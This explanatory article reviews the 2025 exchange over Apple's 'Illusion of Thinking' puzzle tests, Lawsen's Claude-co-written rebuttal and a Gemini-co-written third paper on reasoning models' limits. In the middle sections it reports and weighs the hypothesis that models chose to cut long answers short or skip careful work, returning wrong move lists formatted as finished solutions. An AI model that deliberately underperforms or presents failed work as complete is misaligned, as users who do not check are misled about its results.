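# The third paper in the "Illusion of Thinking" exchange on the limits of reasoning models

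## What did the Apple paper test, and what did it find?

The "Illusion of Thinking" exchange is a dispute that began in June 2025 over the limits of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. In the first paper (the Apple paper), six Apple researchers reported that such models fail completely on puzzles past a certain size. A reply credited to Anthropic's model Claude Opus and Alex Lawsen (the rebuttal) attributed the failures to the design of the test. A further reply (the third paper), credited to "G. Pro and V. Dantas" and partly written by Google's model Gemini, accepted much of the rebuttal but argued that the models still have a real weakness in execution, meaning writing out every step of a solution correctly and in order.

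### Reasoning models and the case for puzzles

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first produces "thinking tokens", often thousands, in which it may try an approach, check it and start again. Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model when its final answer is right. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in autumn 2024. By June 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025), reasoning models had become key to the industry's recent advances.

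Most of the evidence for the value of thinking tokens came from mathematics and programming benchmarks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned this evidence in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Benchmark problems and their solutions circulate on the web, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem called contamination. Testers also cannot make a competition problem slightly harder while keeping everything else about it fixed.

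In a preliminary comparison, Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They gave both members of each pair the same total number of tokens. Ordinary models write shorter answers, so they could make more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American school competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems.

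The widening gap could mean that reasoning helps more as problems get harder, or that the models had seen fewer of the newer problems in training. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier, yet the models scored lower on them. That points towards contamination but doesn't prove it, so the Apple team turned to puzzles. A puzzle's prompt can state all the rules, the experimenter can raise the difficulty in small steps, and a short program can check every move.

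### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the whole stack on the third peg. Each move lifts the top disk off one peg and puts it on another, and no disk may ever rest on one smaller than itself. With three disks the shortest solution takes 7 moves:

1. the small disk goes to the third peg;
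2. the middle disk goes to the second peg;
3. the small disk goes on top of the middle disk;
4. the large disk goes to the third peg;
5. the small disk goes back to the first peg;
6. the middle disk goes on top of the large disk;
7. the small disk goes on top of the middle disk.

The first three moves shift a two-disk tower out of the way, the fourth moves the largest disk, and the last three put the two-disk tower back on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks. To move N disks, a player moves N − 1 disks aside, moves the largest, and moves the N − 1 disks back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. The list of moves to write out therefore grows quickly even though the method stays the same. The minimum is 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

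River Crossing resembles the old missionaries-and-cannibals problem. N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Two pairs can cross in five trips in a boat for two: the second pair crosses, the second agent rows back, both agents cross, the first agent rows back, and the first pair crosses. Three pairs need 11 trips. For larger groups, the Apple team used a boat for three.

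In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers face each other in a line with one empty space between them, and the player must swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but it cannot move backward. The shortest solution takes (N+1)^2 − 1 moves, or 15 with three checkers a side. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack. The team split the blocks between two stacks and asked for a single stack that interleaved them, so the solver had to take both stacks apart first. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

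### How the test worked

The main experiment reused the matched pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each pair shares the same underlying model, so a difference in results should come from the reasoning training and the extra text. Shojaee and colleagues also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium and high settings. OpenAI does not reveal o3-mini's intermediate text, so they could measure its success rates and token counts but not inspect its reasoning. The version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 adds one more pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

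The team analysed 25 attempts per model for each puzzle at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens in one reply. The prompt contained the rules, a small worked example and instructions to give the complete list of moves in a fixed format.

A simulator then ran the list of moves. For Tower of Hanoi, it checked that each move named a real peg, that the peg held a disk, that the disk being moved was on top, and that it did not land on a smaller one. Any legal solution to Tower of Hanoi counted, even if it wasn't the shortest. But the scoring gave no credit for a partly correct answer. For the eight-disk tower, an answer with 254 correct moves and one illegal move scored the same as a blank one.

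### Results

Shojaee and colleagues divided the results into three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly better. On large puzzles, both scored about zero. Reasoning delayed this collapse in accuracy but did not prevent it in any of the reasoning models studied.

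The size at which the collapse came varied a good deal from puzzle to puzzle, and somewhat between models.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size N | Where success fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; 9 disks (511 moves) for DeepSeek R1 |
| River Crossing | roughly in step with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N+1)^2 − 1 | solutions of the order of ten moves |
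| Blocks World | roughly in step with N | about 30 blocks for DeepSeek R1 |

Some of the declines were more gradual than the word "collapse" suggests. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers before it failed at nine. In Blocks World, its accuracy was already down to 44.1% at four blocks, long before it reached zero.

Across puzzles, the number of moves required does not predict when a model's accuracy collapses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. "The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that the models had little chance to learn River Crossing with more than two pairs because examples are scarce on the web. That is plausible, but it is in tension with the paper's reason for choosing puzzles, which was to avoid the problem of training data. If exposure in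 training decides which puzzles a model can solve, the problem remains, and a comparison between two puzzles partly measures how familiar the model is with each.

The authors were most surprised that the reasoning models began to write fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The count had risen with puzzle size until then, and it fell even though the puzzles were getting harder and the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This matters because the case for reasoning models rests on the idea that more computation at the time of answering produces better answers, and here the models left available computation unused.

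The team also examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's intermediate text, running each candidate solution through the simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to produce wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. In one sample from the Apple paper, Claude solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then went over the same moves six more times. On moderately sized puzzles, wrong attempts came first and the correct one late. Past the point of collapse, the text contained no correct solutions. In Tower of Hanoi, correct solutions still appeared late in the text with seven disks, but none appeared with eight.

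### Measurement and interpretation

Shojaee and colleagues measured success rates and token counts for a handful of models on four puzzles under one scoring rule. Their broader claims drew attention. In a passage that Tech Brew quoted, they wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also read the fall in thinking tokens as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far reasoning can scale with difficulty.

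The data do not establish that the barrier is fundamental. The fall in thinking tokens shows that the models stopped writing sooner, but not why. A limit built into this kind of model could produce the pattern, but so could a habit learned in training that different training might remove. The collapse came at different puzzle sizes for different models, and at larger sizes for reasoning models than for their ordinary counterparts, so a change in training had already moved the threshold once. Showing that the barrier is fundamental would require evidence that it stays in place as models improve, which a study of one generation of models, all from early 2025 or before, cannot provide. The authors conceded that their puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning and that they could not examine the inner workings of the commercial models.

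The Apple researchers put the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt and saw no improvement, which is their better evidence for a deep problem. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, relied on this result when explaining the paper to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

### Reception

The Apple paper came out shortly before the company's annual developer conference, and people immediately began arguing about it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, said its conclusions were "being vastly overstated", Tech Brew reported, and compared the discussion to earlier predictions of an AI collapse that had not come true. The software developer Simon Willison considered the paper a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to expose weaknesses in language models. He thought it had received far more attention than it deserved, and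 attributed this to its title, which appealed to people who already believed the technology was over-hyped.

Gary Marcus, the most prominent voice on the other side, wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the results were "pretty devastating" to large language models. More than 150,000 people read the original newsletter version, *The Guardian* ran an adaptation, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, republished the essay.

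Marcus saw the results as support for an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks generalize well within the range of examples they have learned from and break down outside it. Tower of Hanoi was an embarrassing example. A bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the game, and a first-year student can write a program that plays it perfectly, but Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk towers and almost none with eight. Marcus concluded that models like Claude or o3 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities.

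Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to carry out long, tedious calculations without error, so a machine that shares the human weakness is a poor example of machine intelligence. Mirzadeh gave a narrower reply to the same objection in a message that Marcus printed. He said that he and his co-authors were claiming that the models' process, judged by the intermediate text, "is not logical and intelligent", not that humans have no limits.

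In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus stressed that some models could manage six disks but collapse by eight, so a user who tested only the small cases would wrongly think the model had mastered the puzzle. That warning about reliability holds whatever caused the collapse. His forecast about AGI does depend on the cause, since it assumes that the limit belongs to the whole approach. Marcus allowed that bigger models might do better, but added that outsiders could never know whether an improvement came from a better model or from training on the particular puzzle. The lack of access to training data also weakens his own explanation of the failures, because nobody could show that six disks fell inside the range of what Claude had learned from and eight fell outside it.

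## What did the rebuttal get right and wrong?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the Apple results came mainly from flaws in the tests. In his view, the Tower of Hanoi tests required more text than the models could write, some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and the number of moves was a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. He also reported a small test in which models wrote a program to solve Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves.

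Lawsen posted two versions of the rebuttal in June 2025 and changed his main argument between them. The Apple team answered the most common criticisms in an appendix to the later version of their paper.

### Authorship

The first version named "C. Opus, Anthropic" as first author and "A. Lawsen, Open Philanthropy" as second. C. Opus was Claude Opus, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, a US philanthropic funder. The second version lists only Lawsen. He explains in a footnote that Claude had done enough to be first author, but listing it broke the rules of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. By his account, he supplied the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the mistake in River Crossing, while Claude did most of the writing.

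Some readers took the paper for Anthropic's official reply. Blackman (2025), in *Anthropic fires back*, reported for the trade outlet RCR Wireless that the company had responded to Apple, and later added a correction. Hongsup Shin of the Austin ML Journal Club made the same mistake as late as November 2025 and corrected it six days later, after hearing from a colleague at Anthropic.

By then Lawsen had long since disowned the paper. In June The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that he called it a joke full of errors. He had not expected so many people to take it seriously, and found going viral "kind of scary". Kellogg, in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's account of a researcher telling him that real conference submissions are often about this good, so what he meant as "obvious satire" did not look like satire to people in the field. Marcus,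 in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, likened it to the Sokal hoax, in which a physicist got a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural studies journal in 1996. He complained that people were still sharing the rebuttal as if it were a real refutation.

The disclosure is a good reason to distrust the rebuttal as an authority, but it doesn't show which of the arguments fail. If a puzzle is impossible, it remains so even if the person who pointed it out was joking. Lawsen also corrected his arithmetic publicly.

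### Output limits

In the first version, Lawsen and Claude argued that the models ran out of room. The Apple prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their thinking. The rebuttal took this to mean that a model had to write out the whole list again each time it added a move. It would write one move at the first step, two at the second, and so on up to the full M = 2^N − 1. At 10 tokens per move, the total is

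10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) ≈ 5(2^N)^2 tokens.

With an output limit of 64,000 tokens, this formula puts the largest solvable tower at six or seven disks. The Apple team had seen accuracy collapse at eight or nine, so the explanation looked persuasive.

The Apple data contradict the rebuttal's original token calculation. By its formula, the eight-disk tower needs about 326,000 tokens, yet DeepSeek R1 solved some eight-disk towers with a limit of 64,000. Commenters also told Lawsen that models do not write out the list of moves repeatedly, and that on large towers they go straight to the final list. He withdrew the calculation in the second version and assumed instead that a model writes the list once, which takes about 10(2^N − 1) tokens plus a small overhead.

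| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Tokens to rewrite it at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |

On the corrected figures, the move list for up to 12 disks fits within a 64,000-token limit, and the list for up to 13 fits within 100,000. The list for eight disks would use only about 1/25 of the 64,000 tokens. So the output limit cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, which was the result in dispute.

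This mistake came from a person, though many commenters had blamed the rebuttal's errors on AI hallucination. According to a footnote in the second version, Claude's draft had assumed that a model writes the list once, and a human reader suggested the other interpretation before publication.

The objection does hold for the largest towers. Writing out the solution for 15 disks takes 327,670 tokens, and the limit was 64,000, so a model's failure there shows nothing about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers of more than 12 disks from the later version of their paper.

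### Did the models choose to stop?

Without the arithmetic, Lawsen fell back on the explanation that the models chose to stop early. His evidence was an output posted by a Twitter user, @scaling01, who had repeated the Tower of Hanoi test. In it, the model wrote that the pattern continues and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen concluded that the models understood the method and chose not to write it all out, though he said they might be "poorly calibrated" about how much room they had.

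Sukhareva (2025), an AI specialist at Siemens, objected in *Thinking about 'the illusion of thinking'* that a single social media post is too little evidence for the rebuttal's conclusion. She added that even the engineer who posted the example did not fully accept that conclusion. The engineer pointed to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, because errors build up over a long answer at higher temperatures.

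The Apple team tested the effect of randomness by running DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness had helped it slightly. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse, though the most likely token can still be wrong.

The main answer to the output-limit objection was based on the first failure move, the position of the first illegal or wrong move in a proposed solution. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten, near move 100 of 1,023. With twelve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 of 4,095. Fifty moves take about 500 tokens, so these answers went wrong long before the models ran short of output space.

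The same figures are evidence against the simplest form of Lawsen's fallback. A model that applied the method correctly and then stopped early would leave a partial list of correct moves, so a decision to be brief does not explain a wrong move at position 40.

They do not rule out a choice made earlier, however. A model might treat a list of 4,095 moves as not worth working out, skip the careful thinking and write a list that soon goes wrong. This would fit the fall in thinking tokens on large puzzles and the odd finding that Claude made its first mistake sooner with twelve disks than with ten. Shojaee and colleagues read that finding as a sign that models apply what they have learned inconsistently. Because Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies in the requested format, they may also have left out some open refusals to write the list. A count of how often models said they were cutting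 the answer short would help to settle this, but neither side published one.

Even if low effort is the right explanation, Lawsen's description of the failures as "reasonable engineering decisions about output length" is still wrong. That description fits a refusal, but a wrong list formatted as a finished solution is a failed answer that would mislead a user who did not check it. Shortening the output would also have saved very little with eight disks, since the whole list takes 2,550 tokens.

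### The impossible River Crossing puzzles

Lawsen was right about River Crossing. Six or more pairs cannot get across in the boat for three that the Apple team gave to larger groups. He cites a mathematical paper for this, but the reason is short:

1. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.
2. A boat for three can then take one pair over, but another pair must bring it back, so the round trip gains nothing. Sending all the agents back would only undo the earlier crossing.
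3. The only way forward is for all the agents still on the starting bank to cross together, which means that at most three can be left there.
4. On the far bank, the first boatload of agents can complete at most three pairs. One of those pairs has to row back, which leaves two.

Two pairs on the far bank and three on the starting bank make five, so at most five pairs can cross. A boat for four removes this limit because two pairs can cross and only one has to return.

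The original Apple tests included these impossible cases and scored every answer to them as a failure, so even a model that correctly replied "this cannot be done" would have received zero. Lawsen wrote as if models had given this reply, but cited no example. In repeating the objection, Blackman misdescribed the impossible puzzle as getting six people across in a three-person boat. Six people are only three pairs, and they can cross even in a two-person boat.

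Shojaee and colleagues dropped all cases with six or more pairs from the later version. Their explanation is evasive. They write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size because the puzzle then needs a boat that holds four, which makes it less useful for testing planning. They do not plainly admit that they had marked models down for failing puzzles that have no solution.

The third paper's defence of the remaining result is much better. The models had mostly failed by three pairs, with the first mistake as early as move 4, even though three pairs can cross and the 11 moves fit easily within any output limit. Sukhareva had made the same point in June, after conceding the error about the larger groups, and the rebuttal doesn't answer it.

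A sample of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking, printed in the Apple paper, suggests what went wrong. On a puzzle with only two pairs, Claude repeatedly rejected legal positions because it misapplied the rule about actors and agents. It then declared a solution correct even though the third trip left the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was on the other bank. One sample cannot show how common such errors were, but here Claude failed to follow a rule consistently over five moves, and neither the length of the answer nor a lack of space could have caused that.

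### Solution length and difficulty

Lawsen's third objection was that the Apple team treated a longer solution as a harder problem. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines every next move, so the work per move stays the same however long the solution is. In Blocks World, the solver faces many possible moves at each step, on the order of N^2 by Lawsen's count, and a bad choice can bury a block it will need later. He argued that this is why a model might get through more than a hundred moves of the first puzzle and still struggle with a much shorter solution in the second.

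The Blocks World prompt made matters worse by asking for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. A reasonably short solution is easy to find with the right method, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large case. A model that followed the instruction might therefore have been working on a harder problem than the one the team was scoring. The prompt in the later version of the Apple paper asks only for "the sequence of moves".

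This is a fair criticism of the prompt, but NP-hardness doesn't show that these particular puzzles were hard. It applies to the general problem, where the blocks can be in any arrangement. The Apple team built all its Blocks World puzzles on one regular pattern, and a hard problem can have easy special cases. Lawsen also didn't show that the word "minimum" lowered any model's score.

In reply, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that computational complexity describes how difficulty grows as puzzles become very large, whereas the models failed on small ones. They also argued that River Crossing should be the easier search, because the three-pair version has far fewer possible sequences of 11 moves than the eight-disk tower has of 255 moves. This misses Lawsen's point that a solver who knows the rule for the tower does not search through sequences.

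The authors then conceded most of the dispute. They wrote that they use solution length mainly to track a model's behaviour within one puzzle, and that nobody can say which of two puzzles is harder for a model without knowing its training data. The two sides therefore largely agree that the number of moves is a poor guide to which puzzle is harder. Accuracy still falls within each puzzle, and Lawsen's own analysis makes that harder to excuse in Tower of Hanoi. If no move is harder than the one before, it is not obvious why a model that can make the first 40 would fail at the next.

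### The rebuttal's own test

Lawsen also asked models to solve the 15-disk tower by writing a function in Lua, a small programming language, that prints the solution. He reported "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. He concluded that the models' reasoning was intact when they didn't have to list all 32,767 moves.

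Lawsen reports too little about the test for it to support much. He gives no number of attempts and no success rates, and he says in a footnote that his budget did not allow enough trials for proper statistics. He calls the four models "the same models", but the Apple experiments had included only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four could plausibly write the program, since the solution to Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. More trials would not have shown whether writing it is evidence of reasoning or only of recall.

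### Lawrence Chan's criticism

Lawrence Chan's response to the Apple paper was meant more seriously than the rebuttal and reached some of the same conclusions. Chan works at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, and Lawsen thanks him for comments on the rebuttal. The Decoder summarised Chan's response.

Like Lawsen, Chan thought thinking tokens fell because the models recognised their limits and looked for another way to answer. He called this, if anything, "evidence of good judgment". The moves at which the models first failed are hard to reconcile with this explanation, as they are with Lawsen's, because the models often gave a wrong list of moves when good judgment would have called for a program or an open refusal.

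Chan's broader argument does not depend on why the models failed. He rejected the choice between true reasoning and mere memorization. People catch a ball using learned shortcuts, without solving equations of motion, and nobody concludes that they cannot think. Language models also work with limited computation and rely on shortcuts. In Chan's view, generalization can grow out of memorization, as a learner moves from single examples to rough rules and then to broader ones. A model's failure to write out a very long list of moves is weak evidence about how far its shortcuts carry over to problems that matter in practice, which is the useful thing to find out.

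He also asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT already give it a code interpreter to run the programs it writes. With that tool, a model can solve the 15-disk tower almost instantly. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about whole AI systems from the Apple results, but it doesn't explain why the models, working without tools, went wrong so early in lists that they had ample room to finish.

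## What did the third paper argue, and does its argument hold?

The third paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, sides with the rebuttal on most points but keeps one of Apple's observations. Its abstract describes an analysis of the two earlier papers and mentions no new experiment. It makes five claims:

- The rebuttal found flaws serious enough to defeat the strongest claims in the Apple paper.
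- Asking for a program tests a different ability from asking for a list of moves.
- The accuracy collapse was an illusion created by the test conditions.
- The models nevertheless have a real weakness in long, exact execution.
- No single kind of test can separate reasoning from recall and from the mechanical execution of a pattern.

### Origin and authorship

The four-page paper is dated 16 June 2025. It has an arXiv submission stamp from 17 June but seems to have no public arXiv listing. This may be because of the rule against AI authors, which had led Lawsen to remove Claude's name from the rebuttal. The full abstract appears in *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning*, a 21 June post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day.

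"G. Pro" is evidently Gemini Pro, a name patterned on "C. Opus". Lawsen explained how he and Claude divided the work, but no similar account from Dantas has surfaced, and it is unclear who Dantas is. Readers therefore cannot tell which arguments came from a person or how carefully anyone checked them.

The third paper is dated the same day Lawsen posted his revised rebuttal. It responds to the first version, since its abstract credits "Opus and Lawsen" and the revised version names only Lawsen. The abstract gives token limits as its first example of a flaw in the Apple tests, so the paper endorsed an argument that Lawsen was already abandoning. He withdrew his original token calculation that same day.

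### Was the collapse an illusion?

The abstract's other example of a flaw, the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, was a real mistake. But Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest towers from the later version of the Apple paper, and the collapse remained. The models still failed on puzzles with solutions well within the output limit, such as Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves.

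The third paper therefore concedes too much when it calls the collapse an illusion. It is right that the Apple paper's strongest claim, about "fundamental barriers", goes beyond the evidence, but the claim would do so even if the tests had contained no mistakes.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with the third paper's own conclusion. If models are bad at long, exact execution, their accuracy should collapse on a test that requires it, and the collapse is a correct measurement. The paper may mean that accuracy really did fall and that only the inference to a failure of reasoning was an illusion. That position is coherent, but it depends on whether carrying out known steps counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues treat it as reasoning, since they wanted to assess whether models could understand a problem, explore possible solutions and execute logical steps.

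### Writing a program and listing the moves

The third paper makes a stronger argument about Lawsen's test, in which models wrote a program to solve the 15-disk tower. A typical program, such as the one on the University of Vermont's teaching page *Towers of Hanoi*, is only a few lines long. It takes the number of disks and prints the moves, using the usual method of moving the smaller disks aside and then back on top of the largest.

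A programmer can change a program that solves the puzzle for 3 disks into one that solves it for 15 by changing one number. The solution grows from 7 moves to 32,767, but the computer generates the moves, so the model writes no more than before. A model that can write the program for 3 disks can therefore write it for 15, and Lawsen's use of the larger puzzle doesn't make the result any stronger.

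The models may also have remembered the program. Teachers have long used the puzzle to introduce recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller case, according to Benander and Benander in *Student Monks*. The training data therefore probably contained many copies of the solution. Lawsen used only the standard version of the puzzle. Changing it so that the textbook program no longer works, for example by starting with the disks scattered over all three pegs, could reduce the role of memory.

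Still, knowing a general procedure is a form of understanding, and arguably a better one than being able to list the moves. The recursive method explains why the puzzle has a solution at every size. A person can produce the list without knowing that, by following two rules:

- On odd-numbered moves, shift the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and return to the first peg after the last.
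- On even-numbered moves, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. Someone who had memorized these rules could make all 255 moves of the eight-disk solution without understanding why the rules work. A correct list of moves might therefore come from following rules, just as a correct program might come from recall, so neither is clear evidence of reasoning.

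People can also have one of the two abilities without the other. Benander and Benander write that students often have trouble following a trace of a recursive program, and that such a short solution can hide how much computer time it needs. A student who loses track halfway through may still understand the method, and the same could be true of a model. This supports the third paper's view that Lawsen tested a different ability than Apple did. Lawsen's result therefore doesn't refute Apple's, because a model that writes the program well can still be bad at listing the moves.

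### Apple's argument about tools

Shojaee and colleagues defend their decision not to let models run the programs they write. They imagine a student in a mathematics exam who complains about having to integrate by hand when software could give the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. The researchers add that programs for the four puzzles are well established and probably in the training data, so using one would reveal nothing about a model's grasp of the problem.

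This is a good reason to test models without tools, but the comparison makes the Tower of Hanoi test look better than it is. A student who integrates by hand usually has to choose a suitable technique for each problem, while a solver who already knows the method for the tower only has to carry it out. Listing 255 moves is closer to doing a very long multiplication in which a single slip loses all the marks. A teacher would learn much less from the result about the student's understanding than about their accuracy.

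The Apple team also appeals to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, well enough to convince the people outside that they know the language. The team uses it to illustrate that a system can use tools effectively without comprehension. But the person in the room succeeds by carrying out written instructions exactly, which is also what the team asked models to do when it gave them the solution method. If the thought experiment counts against treating tool use as evidence of understanding, it also counts against treating the execution of a given method as evidence of understanding.

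Their remaining argument is more practical. They ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. Later work suggests that these abilities are less closely tied than the question implies. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. Their system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to write programs, which a computer then runs and scores. A model in this system can make many mistakes and still contribute because the scoring filters out bad programs, whereas the Apple tests had no such filter.

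Marcus accepts that models can solve some of these puzzles with code and calls this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", an approach that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic programs. He thinks the models need the code because they cannot solve the puzzles reliably without it. This is compatible with Chan's objection to judging language models without their tools. Both accept that a model with a code interpreter can do things it cannot do alone, but they draw opposite conclusions about how promising language models are.

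### The evidence for a weakness in execution

The third paper's main positive claim is that reasoning models have "a brittleness in sustained, high-fidelity, step-by-step execution". The best evidence for it in the Apple paper comes from runs where the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues expected this to help, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following instructions. It made no meaningful difference for Tower of Hanoi, where accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks.

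Critics objected that the models probably knew the algorithm already, so the prompt gave them nothing new. In response, the Apple team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which has a less familiar solution and needs fewer moves. With N checkers a side, each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes N^2 jumps, and 2N slides cover the remaining distance. Four checkers a side therefore take 16 jumps and 8 slides. Again, giving the models the algorithm brought no meaningful improvement.

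These results make it unlikely that the models failed mainly because they could not find the method. But they don't show whether the models were unable to carry it out or unwilling, in the sense that training had given them a habit of not working carefully through long lists. A model given the algorithm doesn't have to find a method, but it still has to write out just as many moves. A model that loses track of the disks, or stops working carefully once the list looks too long, would therefore fail at about the same puzzle size with or without the algorithm. We also can't tell from a success rate whether a model followed the algorithm and made a mistake, or ignored it and wrote moves from habit.

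Unwillingness is a weaker explanation for the failures on Checker Jumping than for those on Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 24 moves take about 240 tokens, a list so short that a model is unlikely to avoid writing it. This suggests that models fail Checker Jumping because they can't solve it, but the failures on a tower with hundreds of moves may have a different cause.

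"Brittleness" is also a vague word for what went wrong. The Apple data don't fit one simple meaning, that every move carries the same small risk of error and a longer list gives more chances to make one. On the eight-disk tower, the first mistake typically came around move 40. If a model had an even chance of getting through 40 equally risky moves, it would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk tower only about 58% of the time, since 0.5^(31/40) ≈ 0.58. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, so its individual moves must have become less reliable on the larger tower, even though the rule for choosing them was the same. The cause could be having more disks to track, or less careful work.

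### Can any single test separate reasoning from recall?

The third paper ends its abstract by claiming that no single method of evaluation can definitively distinguish reasoning, "knowledge retrieval" and "pattern execution". Elsewhere, in a sentence quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, it describes the difficulty as "distinguishing true, generalizable reasoning from sophisticated pattern matching of familiar problems". The blog's author took the paper to mean, at the least, that AI reasoning is hard to evaluate.

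Few people would dispute that, and other evidence supports it. Quanta Magazine describes Santa Fe Institute research in which reasoning models used "surface-level" shortcuts to do very well on a carefully designed set of analogy-like visual puzzles. The high scores alone would have suggested that the models had grasped the intended patterns.

The claim is less discouraging than it sounds, because several imperfect tests can together rule out explanations that each test alone would leave open. Suppose a model writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but cannot list the moves, even with the algorithm in the prompt. Then not knowing the method is a poor explanation for the failure, whether the model worked the method out or remembered it. The published evidence comes close to this case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model that both Lawsen and the Apple team tested. But Lawsen gave no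 success rates, and he asked for a 15-disk program, while the informative failures in the Apple tests came at eight to twelve disks.

Neither experiment varied the length of the answer while keeping the individual steps the same. A tester could do that by showing the model a position from the middle of the eight-disk solution and asking only for the next move. If the model got that move wrong, a habit of cutting long lists short could not explain the error. If it answered correctly from nearly every position but still failed to write the whole list, the problem would be keeping the sequence going.

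## What have later experiments shown about long sequences of steps?

A model that gets nearly every move right can still fail a long puzzle, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If each step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and the model never repairs a mistake, it completes T steps with probability p^T. To have a 50% chance of solving the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, it must get each move right about 99.73% of the time. The required accuracy rises to about 99.93% for ten disks and 99.99993% for twenty disks, which take over a million moves.

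Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the longest task a model can finish at a chosen success rate s. The length in steps is ln s / ln p, where p is the model's accuracy on each step. At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete 693. The task can be about ten times longer, even though the gain in accuracy would hardly show on a short test.

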